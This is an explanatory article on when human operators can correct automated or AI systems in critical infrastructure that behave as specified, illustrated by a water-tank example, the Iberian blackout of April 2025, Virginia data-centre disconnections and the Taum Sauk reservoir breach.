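# Human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure: when engineers can correct a system that is behaving as specified

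## What it takes to correct a system that is following its instructions

Power grids, water networks, flood defences and emergency services depend on computers to open valves, start pumps, hold voltages steady and help sort emergency calls, while a small number of people on duty watch. Human oversight means keeping those people able to notice and correct problems. Much of this automation follows fixed rules that engineers wrote years ago, but some now uses artificial intelligence (AI), in particular models that learn their behaviour from data. Both kinds of system can break down, but they can also do harm while working exactly as their designers intended, in which case there is no fault to repair.

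### Harm without a malfunction

In an invented example, a town's water tank holds 1,000 cubic metres. Its controller refills the tank at night, when electricity is cheap, and during the day starts the pumps only if the level falls to 30%. One afternoon, with the tank 60% full, a warehouse catches fire. Hydrants and households together draw 10 cubic metres a minute. The pumps stay off for the first half hour because the level is still above 30%, and once they start, they deliver only 6 cubic metres a minute. The tank runs dry 105 minutes after the fire starts, but the fire crew needs water for 120 minutes.

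The level gauge was accurate, the pumps worked and the controller followed its rules. The fault was in the specification, which is everything that defines what a system is meant to do: its objective, rules, limits and settings, and the assumptions behind them. A system behaves as specified when it acts in line with all of these, whether or not the result is good. If the gauge had stuck at 60%, this would have been a malfunction, and a technician could have fixed it by replacing the gauge. The difference matters to whoever is on duty because alarms and self-tests mostly compare a machine's behavior with its specification, and that comparison doesn't reveal faults in the specification itself.

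Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around this problem. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) recounts an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so it stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the air. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

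Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a part will meet its specification over time under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system, so she thinks it is meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing what it is connected to. She therefore treats accidents as failures of control in her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). A controller, human or machine, acts on a process, receives feedback, and uses an internal model of the process's state to decide what to do next. Safety depends on constraints that the controllers must enforce. In the reactor, water had to flow whenever catalyst did, so the software had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing, when no controller enforces it, or when a controller's model no longer matches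 the plant.

A specification can cause harm in at least three ways. One is that its objective omits something that matters. The tank controller's rules, for example, cover electricity prices and water levels but not fire-fighting.

Conditions can also move outside the range that the specification's writers assumed. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives an example from the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Scientists had once shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, and designers and operators still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

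Finally, components that each work as specified can cause an accident together. At Moerdijk an automatic protection system closed a gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended. Closing the outlet also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

Leveson writes that most losses involving software now come from errors in the requirements. She cites her own 2012 work and a paper from 1992, so this is an expert's judgement more than a current count. She also reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team with decades of experience reviewed the design using HAZOP, a standard method that looks for possible deviations from normal operation. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement concerning a gas supply valve, and that gap contributed to a hydrogen fire. The team's experience and the number of recommendations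 make carelessness an unlikely explanation, though this is only one plant, and Leveson uses it to argue for a rival method based on STAMP.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply Leveson's framework to systems with AI components and note that each AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, judge that the most consequential weaknesses of AI in infrastructure come less from outright malfunction than from designs that don't account for unexpected events. Models learn from historical data, and a cascading failure may not resemble anything in that data. This gap is also harder to find in advance in a learned model, because the model may contain no explicit rule, like the tank's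 30% rule, that an engineer could read and check against the possibility of a fire.

### The control room

The people who might catch the problem usually sit in a control room, often far from the equipment. Sensors measure levels, pressures, flows and voltages, and telemetry carries the measurements to the control room. There, a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) displays them and sends the operators' commands back. Controllers beside the equipment regulate it from moment to moment.

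AI can enter at several points along this chain. In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), with partners in other countries, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It describes small predictive models that run inside local controllers, and others that search SCADA data for early signs of equipment trouble. It advises that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings. It also recommends that operators record an AI component's inputs and outputs. This record is a decision log, and some logs include the system's stated reasons for acting. Investigators can work through a log for weeks, but it is much less useful to an operator in the middle of an incident.

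Two arrangements for human oversight are common. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, meaning stop it, replace it or reverse what it is doing. In practice, the difference is that an in-the-loop system waits if nobody responds, while an on-the-loop system carries on.

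Sharma and Pursiainen would require human approval for high-consequence steps, such as restoring service after a failure, but only supervision in steady operation. For balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, they would rely instead on safeguards in the design, because people are too slow to approve or supervise the work. They also add a strategic role, the human in command, who sets the machine's goals and limits. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution wherever AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

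### Five conditions for a correction

Several authors have listed what an overseer needs. Leveson's 2004 paper takes four requirements for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a goal, the power to affect the system, a model of it, and a way to find out its state. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) focuses more on the person, listing causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time, authority, and a means of changing the outcome, and describes approval without these as largely formal.

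These lists can be summarized as five conditions for correcting a system that is following its instructions. The person on duty needs a signal that shows the harm, a standard other than the specification for judging it, enough time, authority to depart from the rules, and a working override with a safe state to fall back on.

The signal can be hard to get. Designers decide beforehand what operators will need to see, and, as Leveson points out, a designer who did not anticipate a situation may not have anticipated the need for information about it either. A situation missing from the rules therefore tends to be missing from the display too. A display can also show something other than what operators need to know. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, an indicator showed that power had reached a valve, and the operators took it to show that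 the valve had moved. Good automatic control can also hide trouble. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), it compensates for the drift in a variable, so the trend may become visible only when it is beyond control.

Even if the signal is there, the operator still needs grounds for calling the outcome bad, and the specification cannot supply them because the system is meeting it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an oversight framework written by 20 researchers from several disciplines, lists professional judgement, established criteria and legal provisions as possible grounds. Bainbridge argued that a person cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Yet the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, which leaves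 it unclear whose decision should prevail. She called the monitor's task impossible. That seems too strong for gross harms, since an operator can know that a fire crew needs water without being better than the computer at scheduling pumps. But her objection holds for subtle harms, such as a schedule that slowly wears out the pumps or leaves one district short of water.

An operator may know that a system needs correcting but lack the authority to correct it. The rules that apply to the machine often apply to the operator too, and someone who breaks them and is wrong may be held solely responsible. Gaube and colleagues therefore count willingness, including a person's tolerance for risk, alongside formal permission and skill.

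An override must put the system in a better state. Switching off a pump is simple, but an aircraft in flight, to use Bainbridge's example, has to be stabilised rather than shut down. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define a known good state and to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, take irreversible actions. People may also be unable to reach an override when they need it. At Moerdijk, workers had to close three containment valves by hand, but the fire kept them away.

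Time is the condition that allows some arithmetic. The time budget is the interval between the first usable sign of trouble and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm. A correction succeeds only if

*detection + diagnosis + decision + execution < time budget*

In the tank example, the fire uses 1,200 cubic metres over two hours, and the tank starts with 600. The pumps must supply the other 600, which takes 100 minutes at 6 cubic metres a minute, so they have to be running by minute 20. Telemetry arrives once a minute, and by minute 2 the readings show an unusually fast fall, which leaves a budget of 18 minutes.

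No alarm sounds because the level is within limits, and the operator notices the fall after 6 minutes. The operator then takes 5 minutes to find out that the cause is a fire and not a burst main, 4 minutes to get a supervisor's permission to run the pumps at the daytime price, and 2 minutes to bring them up to full flow. The total is 17 minutes, which is just enough. The table shows what happens if the supervisor is hard to reach, and if the utility then adds an alarm for how fast the level falls.

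| Minutes spent on | Supervisor answers | Supervisor hard to reach | Hard to reach, with the new alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Execution | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total (budget: 18) | 17 | 22 | 17 |

Five minutes lost getting permission do as much damage as five lost to a poor display, and time saved at one stage can make up for time lost at another. But the operator does not know that 18 minutes are available, because that depends on how long the fire will burn, which no one can know until afterwards.

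When there is very little time, rearranging the stages will not help. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown usable if the process can run safely without intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She wrote that only a reliable automatic response will do when a failure runs its course in a few seconds, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

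### Watching a machine that is usually right

The inequality assumes an operator who is alert, practised and up to date, and supervising automation tends to undermine all three. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Bainbridge's paper remains the classic account. She concluded from vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill also fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner.

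An operator also needs a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this. In the tank example, 15 minutes would use up most of the time available.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Her last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her evidence came from the process plants and flight decks of her day, but *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. CISA and ASD's ACSC expect heavy reliance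 on AI to weaken manual skills in the same way.

A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's outputs or actions without checking them enough. It can affect even an operator who has all the necessary skill and information. According to Gaube and colleagues, later research has found that some overseers miss inaccurate AI outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and some introduce their own errors and biases. They add that explanations of an AI's output do not guarantee that people will understand it or intervene reliably.

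Not all of this is carelessness. If the tank controller has been right on a thousand afternoons, an operator who overrides it on a hunch will usually be wrong. A system that behaves as specified often deserves its good record, but operators can't use that record to predict when the specification will stop matching real conditions.

Researchers and regulators disagree about how far human oversight can be relied on. Many see it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, mainly because people can notice what a rule leaves out. Sharma and Pursiainen hold that people also keep an advantage in reading context and in reframing a problem when events go beyond what the model can handle. Critics reply that badly designed oversight is worse than a weak safeguard, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm they are unable to prevent and reassures everyone else. Gaube and colleagues set out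 both positions and treat the illusion of control as the most serious danger.

Much of the dispute is about whether the five conditions can all hold at once, in one control room, during the critical minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes to make this easier by restricting what a system may do without further authorisation, so that people need to judge only the decisions with large consequences. That helps when there is time to judge them, but the critics have their strongest case when there is not, as in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, when the grid collapsed faster than anyone could switch equipment by hand.

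## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: a collapse faster than manual switching

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. No AI was in charge of the grid. Local controllers ran the power plants by fixed rules, and protective relays could disconnect them. In the control room of Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission network, people switched much of the voltage equipment by hand. Much of what they supervised did what its rules required, but the grid still collapsed in about 90 seconds.

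More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two engineers from Austrian and Hungarian operators unaffected by the blackout. The panel's final report of March 2026, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), found that many factors interacted to cause the collapse and no single one explains it. This was the first blackout on the European system caused by excessively high voltage.

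### How a grid ends up with too much voltage

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a network. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage damages equipment, so power plants disconnect themselves when it passes a set threshold.

Voltage rises and falls mostly with reactive power. This is energy that, in every cycle of an alternating-current grid, flows into the electric and magnetic fields around the equipment and back out without doing any work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar), and active power, which does the work, in megawatts (MW). According to Intereconomía's *Red Eléctrica, responsable de control de tensión, según la Aelec* (2025), a surplus of reactive power raises the voltage and a shortage lowers it, so people or equipment must keep adjusting the balance.

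Transmission lines themselves produce reactive power and also absorb it. Roughly,

*net reactive power from a line = B × V² − X × I²*

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs more than it produces. A lightly loaded one has a surplus, and because the first term grows with the square of the voltage, a rise in voltage adds to that surplus.

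A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power when an operator connects it to the grid, and it can only be fully on or off. The large rotating generators in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants can vary how much they absorb from moment to moment. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that these generators were the only fast automatic source of voltage control in central and southern Spain. On 28 April, fewer of the large generators assigned to control voltage were running than on any earlier day of 2025. One of the two planned for the southwest had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not scheduled a replacement.

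### Why a solar plant that cuts its output pushes the voltage up

Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor. Power factor is active power divided by √(active power² + reactive power²), so fixing it also fixes the ratio of reactive to active power. EPRI gives the permitted range as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar of reactive power for every megawatt it produces, and at 1 it absorbs none.

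Suppose a solar plant is producing 100 MW at that setting and absorbing 20 Mvar. The market price drops below zero, and the owner cuts output to 40 MW. The controller keeps the ratio constant, so absorption falls to 8 Mvar. The other 12 Mvar stay in the network and raise the voltage. The lines leaving the plant also carry less current, so they absorb less reactive power, which raises the voltage further. The controller does not respond to the rising voltage because its rule depends only on the plant's output. If the voltage climbs high enough to disconnect the plant, the remaining 8 Mvar of absorption are lost too.

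A plant in voltage control mode would instead absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. Spanish plants had the hardware for this. The rules had required renewable plants to have the capability for many years, but nobody used it, according to a presentation EPRI (2025) gave a few weeks after the blackout. According to EPRI's later review, almost every other grid with a lot of wind and solar power gave up fixed power factors ten to twenty years ago, though the old approach can work if the operator buys enough fast voltage control elsewhere. Spain's plants were therefore following a specification that assumed the rest of the grid had enough fast voltage control, and by 2025 that assumption had become doubtful. Prices often went negative, the market had moved to 15-minute trading intervals in March, and no general limit applied to how fast a plant could change its output.

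### From the first oscillation to the collapse

Voltages had been swinging since about 10:30 that morning. A separate problem, oscillating power flows, began at 12:03. Generators across continental Europe turn in step, and if groups of them speed up and slow down against each other, power surges back and forth along the lines between them. The first oscillation lasted until 12:08 and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. The panel traced it to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22, was a slow swing across the continent, with one cycle about every five seconds.

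Red Eléctrica and its French counterpart, RTE, had agreed beforehand how to respond to oscillations. According to Modern Power Systems, operators reduced exports from Spain to France, reconnected lines in southern Spain and changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries. The panel judged that these measures damped the oscillations. The measures also raised the voltage, for the physical reasons described above.

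Operators reduced exports by turning down renewable plants, because most conventional plants were already near their minimum output and were needed for voltage control. The lower exports left lines lightly loaded, and the renewable plants, which ran at a fixed power factor, absorbed less reactive power as their output fell. Operators also reconnected lines they had earlier taken out of service to hold the voltage down, and each line added its surplus reactive power back to the grid. Because the voltage dipped during the swings, they disconnected shunt reactors. EPRI counted 17 reactors switched out and 5 lines switched in within a single ten-minute period.

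EPRI rates the damping less highly than the panel does. Its analysis of grid measurements found close to zero damping during the swings, and its reviewers think the operators' measures treated symptoms, because oscillations kept returning through the morning. The two findings are compatible, since the swings did die away but the operators did not remove their cause. The operators followed an agreed procedure for oscillations, but it left the grid more exposed to a danger that the procedure did not address.

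By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kV, within the Spanish limit of 435 kV. The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation of its findings, with Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The time of the final loss of power comes from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
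| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
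| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout |

If all the plants behind the first 500 MW reduction were at a power factor of 0.98, they stopped absorbing about 100 Mvar of reactive power, and the three disconnections that followed removed up to 400 Mvar more of absorption. These are upper limits, since some plants may have had a power factor closer to 1. Whatever the amounts, each disconnection raised the voltage, because the plant stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less load. The higher voltage then disconnected the next plant.

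### Which equipment followed the rules

The renewable plants at fixed power factor behaved as specified. So did the emergency defence plans in both countries, the panel confirmed. These plans were designed for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and they respond by automatically disconnecting customers in stages. They could not correct the voltage, and EPRI thinks that disconnecting customers may have made it worse by again reducing the load on the lines. In the panel's simulations, more spinning machinery to steady the frequency would not have preserved the connection with Europe either.

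Spanish rules also allowed the 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe keeps such grids below 420 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when the plant entered service, so the grid could be within its legal limit while power plants were 5 kV or less from disconnecting.

Other equipment did not comply with the rules. Protection on some generators was set to disconnect them at voltages lower than the rules required them to withstand, and some generators disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. It is uncertain how many disconnections broke the rules. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that, because fault records were missing, the panel could not establish why some units disconnected before the blackout.

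Several large conventional generators also absorbed less reactive power than required, although the panel noted that some may have been exempt. The rule required a generator to meet its target in only 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss three of the twelve samples, or 15 minutes in total, and still comply. Because the 90-second collapse was shorter than one sample, a generator could have contributed nothing during it without breaking this rule. The rule also did not specify how quickly a generator should respond. Generators that missed the target more often than allowed faced no financial penalty.

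So the blackout resulted from a combination of malfunction, non-compliance and faulty specification. The panel thinks none of these factors would have caused it alone, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Full compliance would probably have slowed the cascade, but most of the region's solar and wind generation still could not have responded to voltage, and the margin before disconnection would still have been at most 5 kV.

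### Seventy-six seconds

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service. The rest could have absorbed reactive power, but operators had to connect it manually, and the panel concluded that they could not do so in time.

Voltages began to rise at 12:32:00, and the disconnections near Badajoz came 76 seconds later. If that was the last moment at which extra reactors would have helped, which is a generous guess, operators had 76 seconds to notice the rise, work out what it meant, and choose and connect the reactors. Voltage was still within limits at 12:32:00, so for part of that time there was little to notice. EPRI describes how operators normally pause between switching actions to see the effect of each one, and how the software that checks whether the grid is secure typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. Both were too slow to help here. In the water tank example,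 a better alarm made up for a slow supervisor, but here even instant detection and permission would have left a person hurriedly switching heavy equipment while the voltage rose out of control.

The grid had been showing signs of trouble for two hours before it collapsed, which is long enough to do things that are impossible in 76 seconds, such as starting a hydroelectric plant. At one point that morning the voltage changed by about 45 kV in five minutes, and some large customers disconnected automatically. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, voltage in the southwest had risen by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV in places. EPRI's reviewers could not find an explanation for why operators had not restarted hydroelectric units that had shut down during the morning. The public reports do discuss gas plants, which take much longer to start.

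The operators seem to have known something was wrong. EPRI listened to recordings of calls between Red Eléctrica's control room and the distribution company in the southwest. The operators discussed a shortage of generators that could control voltage in the south and mentioned the market's merit order, which runs the cheapest plants first, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they believed they were allowed to override that order. If they did not, they lacked authority that morning, or at least a clear understanding of it, and more time would not have given them either.

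EPRI's review needs to be read with some care because Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a direct interest in where the blame falls, paid for it, and Endesa supplied the recordings. Hindsight can also distort judgments of the operators. Spain had had voltage problems for years without a blackout, so an operator who ordered expensive plants to start on every such morning would nearly always have been wrong to expect one. The same record also fits the description in EPRI's review, that operators gradually became less sensitive to warnings as they got used to limits being exceeded without consequences.

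### What the control room could not see

Some of the missing information concerned rooftop solar. Transmission and distribution operators could not see most installations below 1 MW, and could not control them. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar installations to the grid, showed that many installations switched off as the voltage rose. To an operator this looks like an increase in demand, and net demand on the distribution networks rose by about 317 MW before the first large disconnection. The panel attributed part of that increase to rooftop solar.

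pv magazine draws attention to another gap in its summary of the panel's report: operators had no real-time display of the difference between the reactive power that the system required and what the generators were supplying. Red Eléctrica planned each day on the assumption that generators would meet their obligations. When some did not, nothing in the control room showed the size of the shortfall directly.

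Even the voltage readings could be misleading, because voltage could be within limits on the 400 kV grid but too high on the plants' side. Many renewable plants connect to that grid through a 220 kV collector network and a transformer. The transformer adjusts itself to keep the 220 kV side steady, but it typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first adjustment. In places, the voltage on the 400 kV side rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. EPRI thinks the first disconnection, near Granada, most likely happened because voltage became too high on the 220 kV side while it was still within limits on the 400 kV side, where the system operator has its interface.

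The official criteria for recording incidents were also too slow to capture the collapse. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces a section of the final report, shows that Spanish voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. The European classification counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the Iberian grid to collapse did not qualify. The oscillations before it did not count as incidents either.

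### Who was responsible

The panel had no mandate to assign blame, but the parties have done so, in predictable ways. In its own report, Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed generators that had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required, and others that had disconnected when they should have stayed connected. It argued that its reactors had worked correctly, but that a device that is only on or off cannot replace generators that are supposed to respond continuously. After the panel reported, Red Eléctrica (2026) stressed that the experts had not questioned its scheduling and that every analysis had shown the system meeting the security criteria in force.

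That defence is accurate, but meeting the criteria is weak evidence of safety if the criteria contributed to the blackout.

Aelec, the association that represents Iberdrola, Endesa and EDP, replies that controlling voltage is Red Eléctrica's job because only Red Eléctrica can see the whole system. A report Aelec commissioned from the consultancy Compass Lexecon and the research institute INESC TEC attributed the blackout to too little capacity to absorb reactive power and poor management of the system by the operator (Strategic Energy, *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report*, 2025). Aelec also wants Spain to adopt the 420 kV limit. Red Eléctrica answers that 435 kV has been the legal limit since at least 1998, and that keeping today's grid below 420 kV would multiply costs without guaranteeing success.

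The Spanish government spread the blame more widely. Its June 2025 report found too little voltage control capacity, planning failures and premature disconnections, according to Giorgi (2025), *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*. The government also said that the ten plants assigned and paid to control voltage that day had failed to do so, according to infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas se adaptan para controlar la tensión de la red*. The government rejects the claim that reliance on renewable energy exposed the country to the blackout. There is a reasonable case for this, since the trouble came from the mode in which renewable plants ran, which was a regulatory choice. CNMC, the Spanish energy regulator, named nobody in its March 2026 report, and El Español complained about this in *La CNMC deja en la oscuridad las causas del apagón* (2026).

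### Automating the reactors

The panel recommends that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically, because manual switching was too slow. A local controller would measure the voltage and connect a reactor when the voltage rose too high. People would no longer do the switching, but they would still decide how many reactors to install, at what voltage each one switches and how long it waits. They would make these decisions months ahead, with time to run simulations.

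Automatic switching is well tried. In France, RTE uses it on about half of its reactors and capacitors, the devices that supply reactive power. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault caused 35 such devices to switch automatically in quick succession, which no human operator could have done by hand. EPRI credits the scheme with helping to prevent a collapse.

Automatic switching can also be wrongly specified. EPRI warns that badly sized or badly placed devices can switch too often or push the voltage from one extreme to the other. During the oscillations at 12:03 and 12:19, a controller that reacted to every dip would have disconnected reactors just as the operators did, but it could have reconnected them without waiting for anyone. It is unclear whether this alone would have prevented the blackout. The panel's simulations indicate that more reserve of reactive power could have stopped the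 cascade, but Red Eléctrica reasonably objects that on-or-off devices are crude. The panel also wants renewable plants to stop operating at a fixed power factor and control voltage continuously wherever possible.

That second change is under way. CNMC opened voltage control to renewable plants in June 2025, and about 50 plants with a combined 4.4 gigawatts (GW) had begun the work by March 2026, as infoLibre's *Las plantas fotovoltaicas comienzan ya a regular la tensión de la red* reported. By the end of October, renewable plants totalling 15 GW, out of a possible 32.5 GW, had passed the tests for following Red Eléctrica's instructions in real time, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* (2026). These plants can provide the service when called on, but do not necessarily provide it all the time. In July CNMC added a simpler option for plants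 that lack the communication equipment to follow real-time instructions, allowing them to hold a fixed target for voltage or reactive power, as El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026) explains.

New equipment is slower to arrive. In May 2026 the government opened consultation on a 607-million-euro plan that includes 28 more reactors and four devices that adjust reactive power continuously (Libertad Digital, *Red Eléctrica, que no asume culpas por el apagón, pide 607 millones*, 2026). In its response, the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica for not carrying out investments already in earlier plans (Monforte, *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*, 2026). More reactors will help in a collapse as fast as this one only if they are already connected or can switch automatically.

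The day after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began what it calls reinforced operation, in which it schedules more gas plants than the market would choose so that more generators can control voltage. Human oversight works here because engineers make these decisions in advance, but the policy is expensive. The cost of such adjustments rose from 2,523 million euros in 2024 to 3,770 million in 2025, according to figures in El Español's *Red Eléctrica y el blindaje para evitar apagones un año después* (2026), though not all of the increase comes from the new policy. CNMC has asked Red Eléctrica to publish how it decides how many generators it needs.

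### Data centres that disconnected themselves in Virginia

In a smaller event in the United States, two sets of automatic rules conflicted even though both were correct. NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *Incident Review* describes how a component failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. The line's protection cut the power and then tried several times to restore it, which is normal practice because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so the surrounding area had six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, though the protection worked correctly each time.

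Many nearby data centres had their own protection, which counted voltage disturbances and typically switched them to backup power after three within a minute. They then stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, which the grid's operators had not expected, and most of it did not return for hours. With less power flowing, the voltage rose to 7% above nominal but no further, so operators had time to lower it by disconnecting capacitors.

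A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of data centres disconnected in the same region. PJM, which operates the grid there, reported that the first disconnections raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect, much as one power plant's disconnection had triggered the next in Spain. Operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes. Six days earlier, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write the first binding reliability standards for such customers, but PJM does not expect the requirements for staying connected through voltage disturbances until 2027.

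## Telemetry that looks normal: the Taum Sauk reservoir and pump scheduling in water networks

Unlike the operators in Spain, who could not see what most rooftop solar panels were doing, operators at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri had a reading of the most important quantity, the water level in a mountaintop reservoir. But the reading was wrong, and on 14 December 2005 automatic pumping overfilled the reservoir and part of the dam around it washed away. No AI was involved, and the pumps followed fixed rules while people monitored them remotely.

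Harm can also build up when every sensor is accurate but none measures the damage. A consultant's 2026 scenario describes an AI that cuts a water utility's electricity bill while slowly cracking its pipes. The scenario is invented, but engineers have studied the physics behind it for years.

### A reservoir with no spillway

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water uphill at night, when the grid has spare power, and letting it run back down through turbines during the day. A two-kilometre ring of piled rock, topped with a three-metre concrete wall, surrounds the 22-hectare upper reservoir.

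No river feeds the reservoir, so its designers left out a spillway, the channel that lets surplus water escape from most reservoirs without damaging the dam. They relied on several layers of automatic controls to stop the pumps, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such plants.

The margin for error had been shrinking. After construction, the rock settled by up to 60 centimetres in places, and the wall sank with it. A gauge on the wall sank by about 30 centimetres, so when it showed the normal full level of 1,596 feet above sea level, the water was at about 1,595. In autumn 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to reduce leaks and painted new markings at the true heights. The target stayed at 1,596 feet, so the water now stood 30 centimetres higher than before and only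 30 centimetres below the lowest point of the wall. The new level sensors could be wrong by 18 centimetres even when working properly.

### How the level sensors came loose

The sensors lay deep in the reservoir and measured the pressure of the water above them. The control computer then calculated

*water level = assumed height of the sensor + depth of water above it*

If a sensor moves up by a metre, it has a metre less water above it. The computer still adds the sensor's old height, so it displays a level that is a metre too low, and the pumps run for longer.

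AmerenUE had installed three of these sensors inside one of the plastic pipes on the reservoir's inner slope. The contractor worried that the original design anchored the pipes poorly and might damage the new liner, so the designers tied the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. The crew changed the design again on site. Water rushed in and out through an opening less than 40 metres away. Fasteners failed, the pipes bowed sideways, and their lower ends moved up the slope. FERC's comparison of the displayed and actual water levels suggests that the sensors were about 1.2 metres too high by the morning of the collapse. Comparing the three sensors' readings could not reveal this, because the sensors had all moved together.

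### Backup probes above the lowest point of the wall

The backup used a different kind of sensor, two metal probes hung near the top of the reservoir. Water touching a probe would complete an electrical circuit and stop the pumps. In the original design, the lower probe was at the normal full level, so it could interfere with routine filling. It tripped a pump within weeks, and over the following months AmerenUE and its contractors made three changes.

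They added a delay, so a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it counted. They also changed the program to require both probes to be wet instead of either one. An engineer who worked on the program guessed that this was for consistency with the probes at the bottom of the reservoir, which had been giving false alarms. Somebody also raised the probes, but nobody FERC interviewed could explain their final heights. There was no formal process for recording or testing changes to the program.

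The probes were still 10 to 18 centimetres below the top of the wall where they hung. But the wall was lower elsewhere, and water would pour over its lowest point before reaching either probe.

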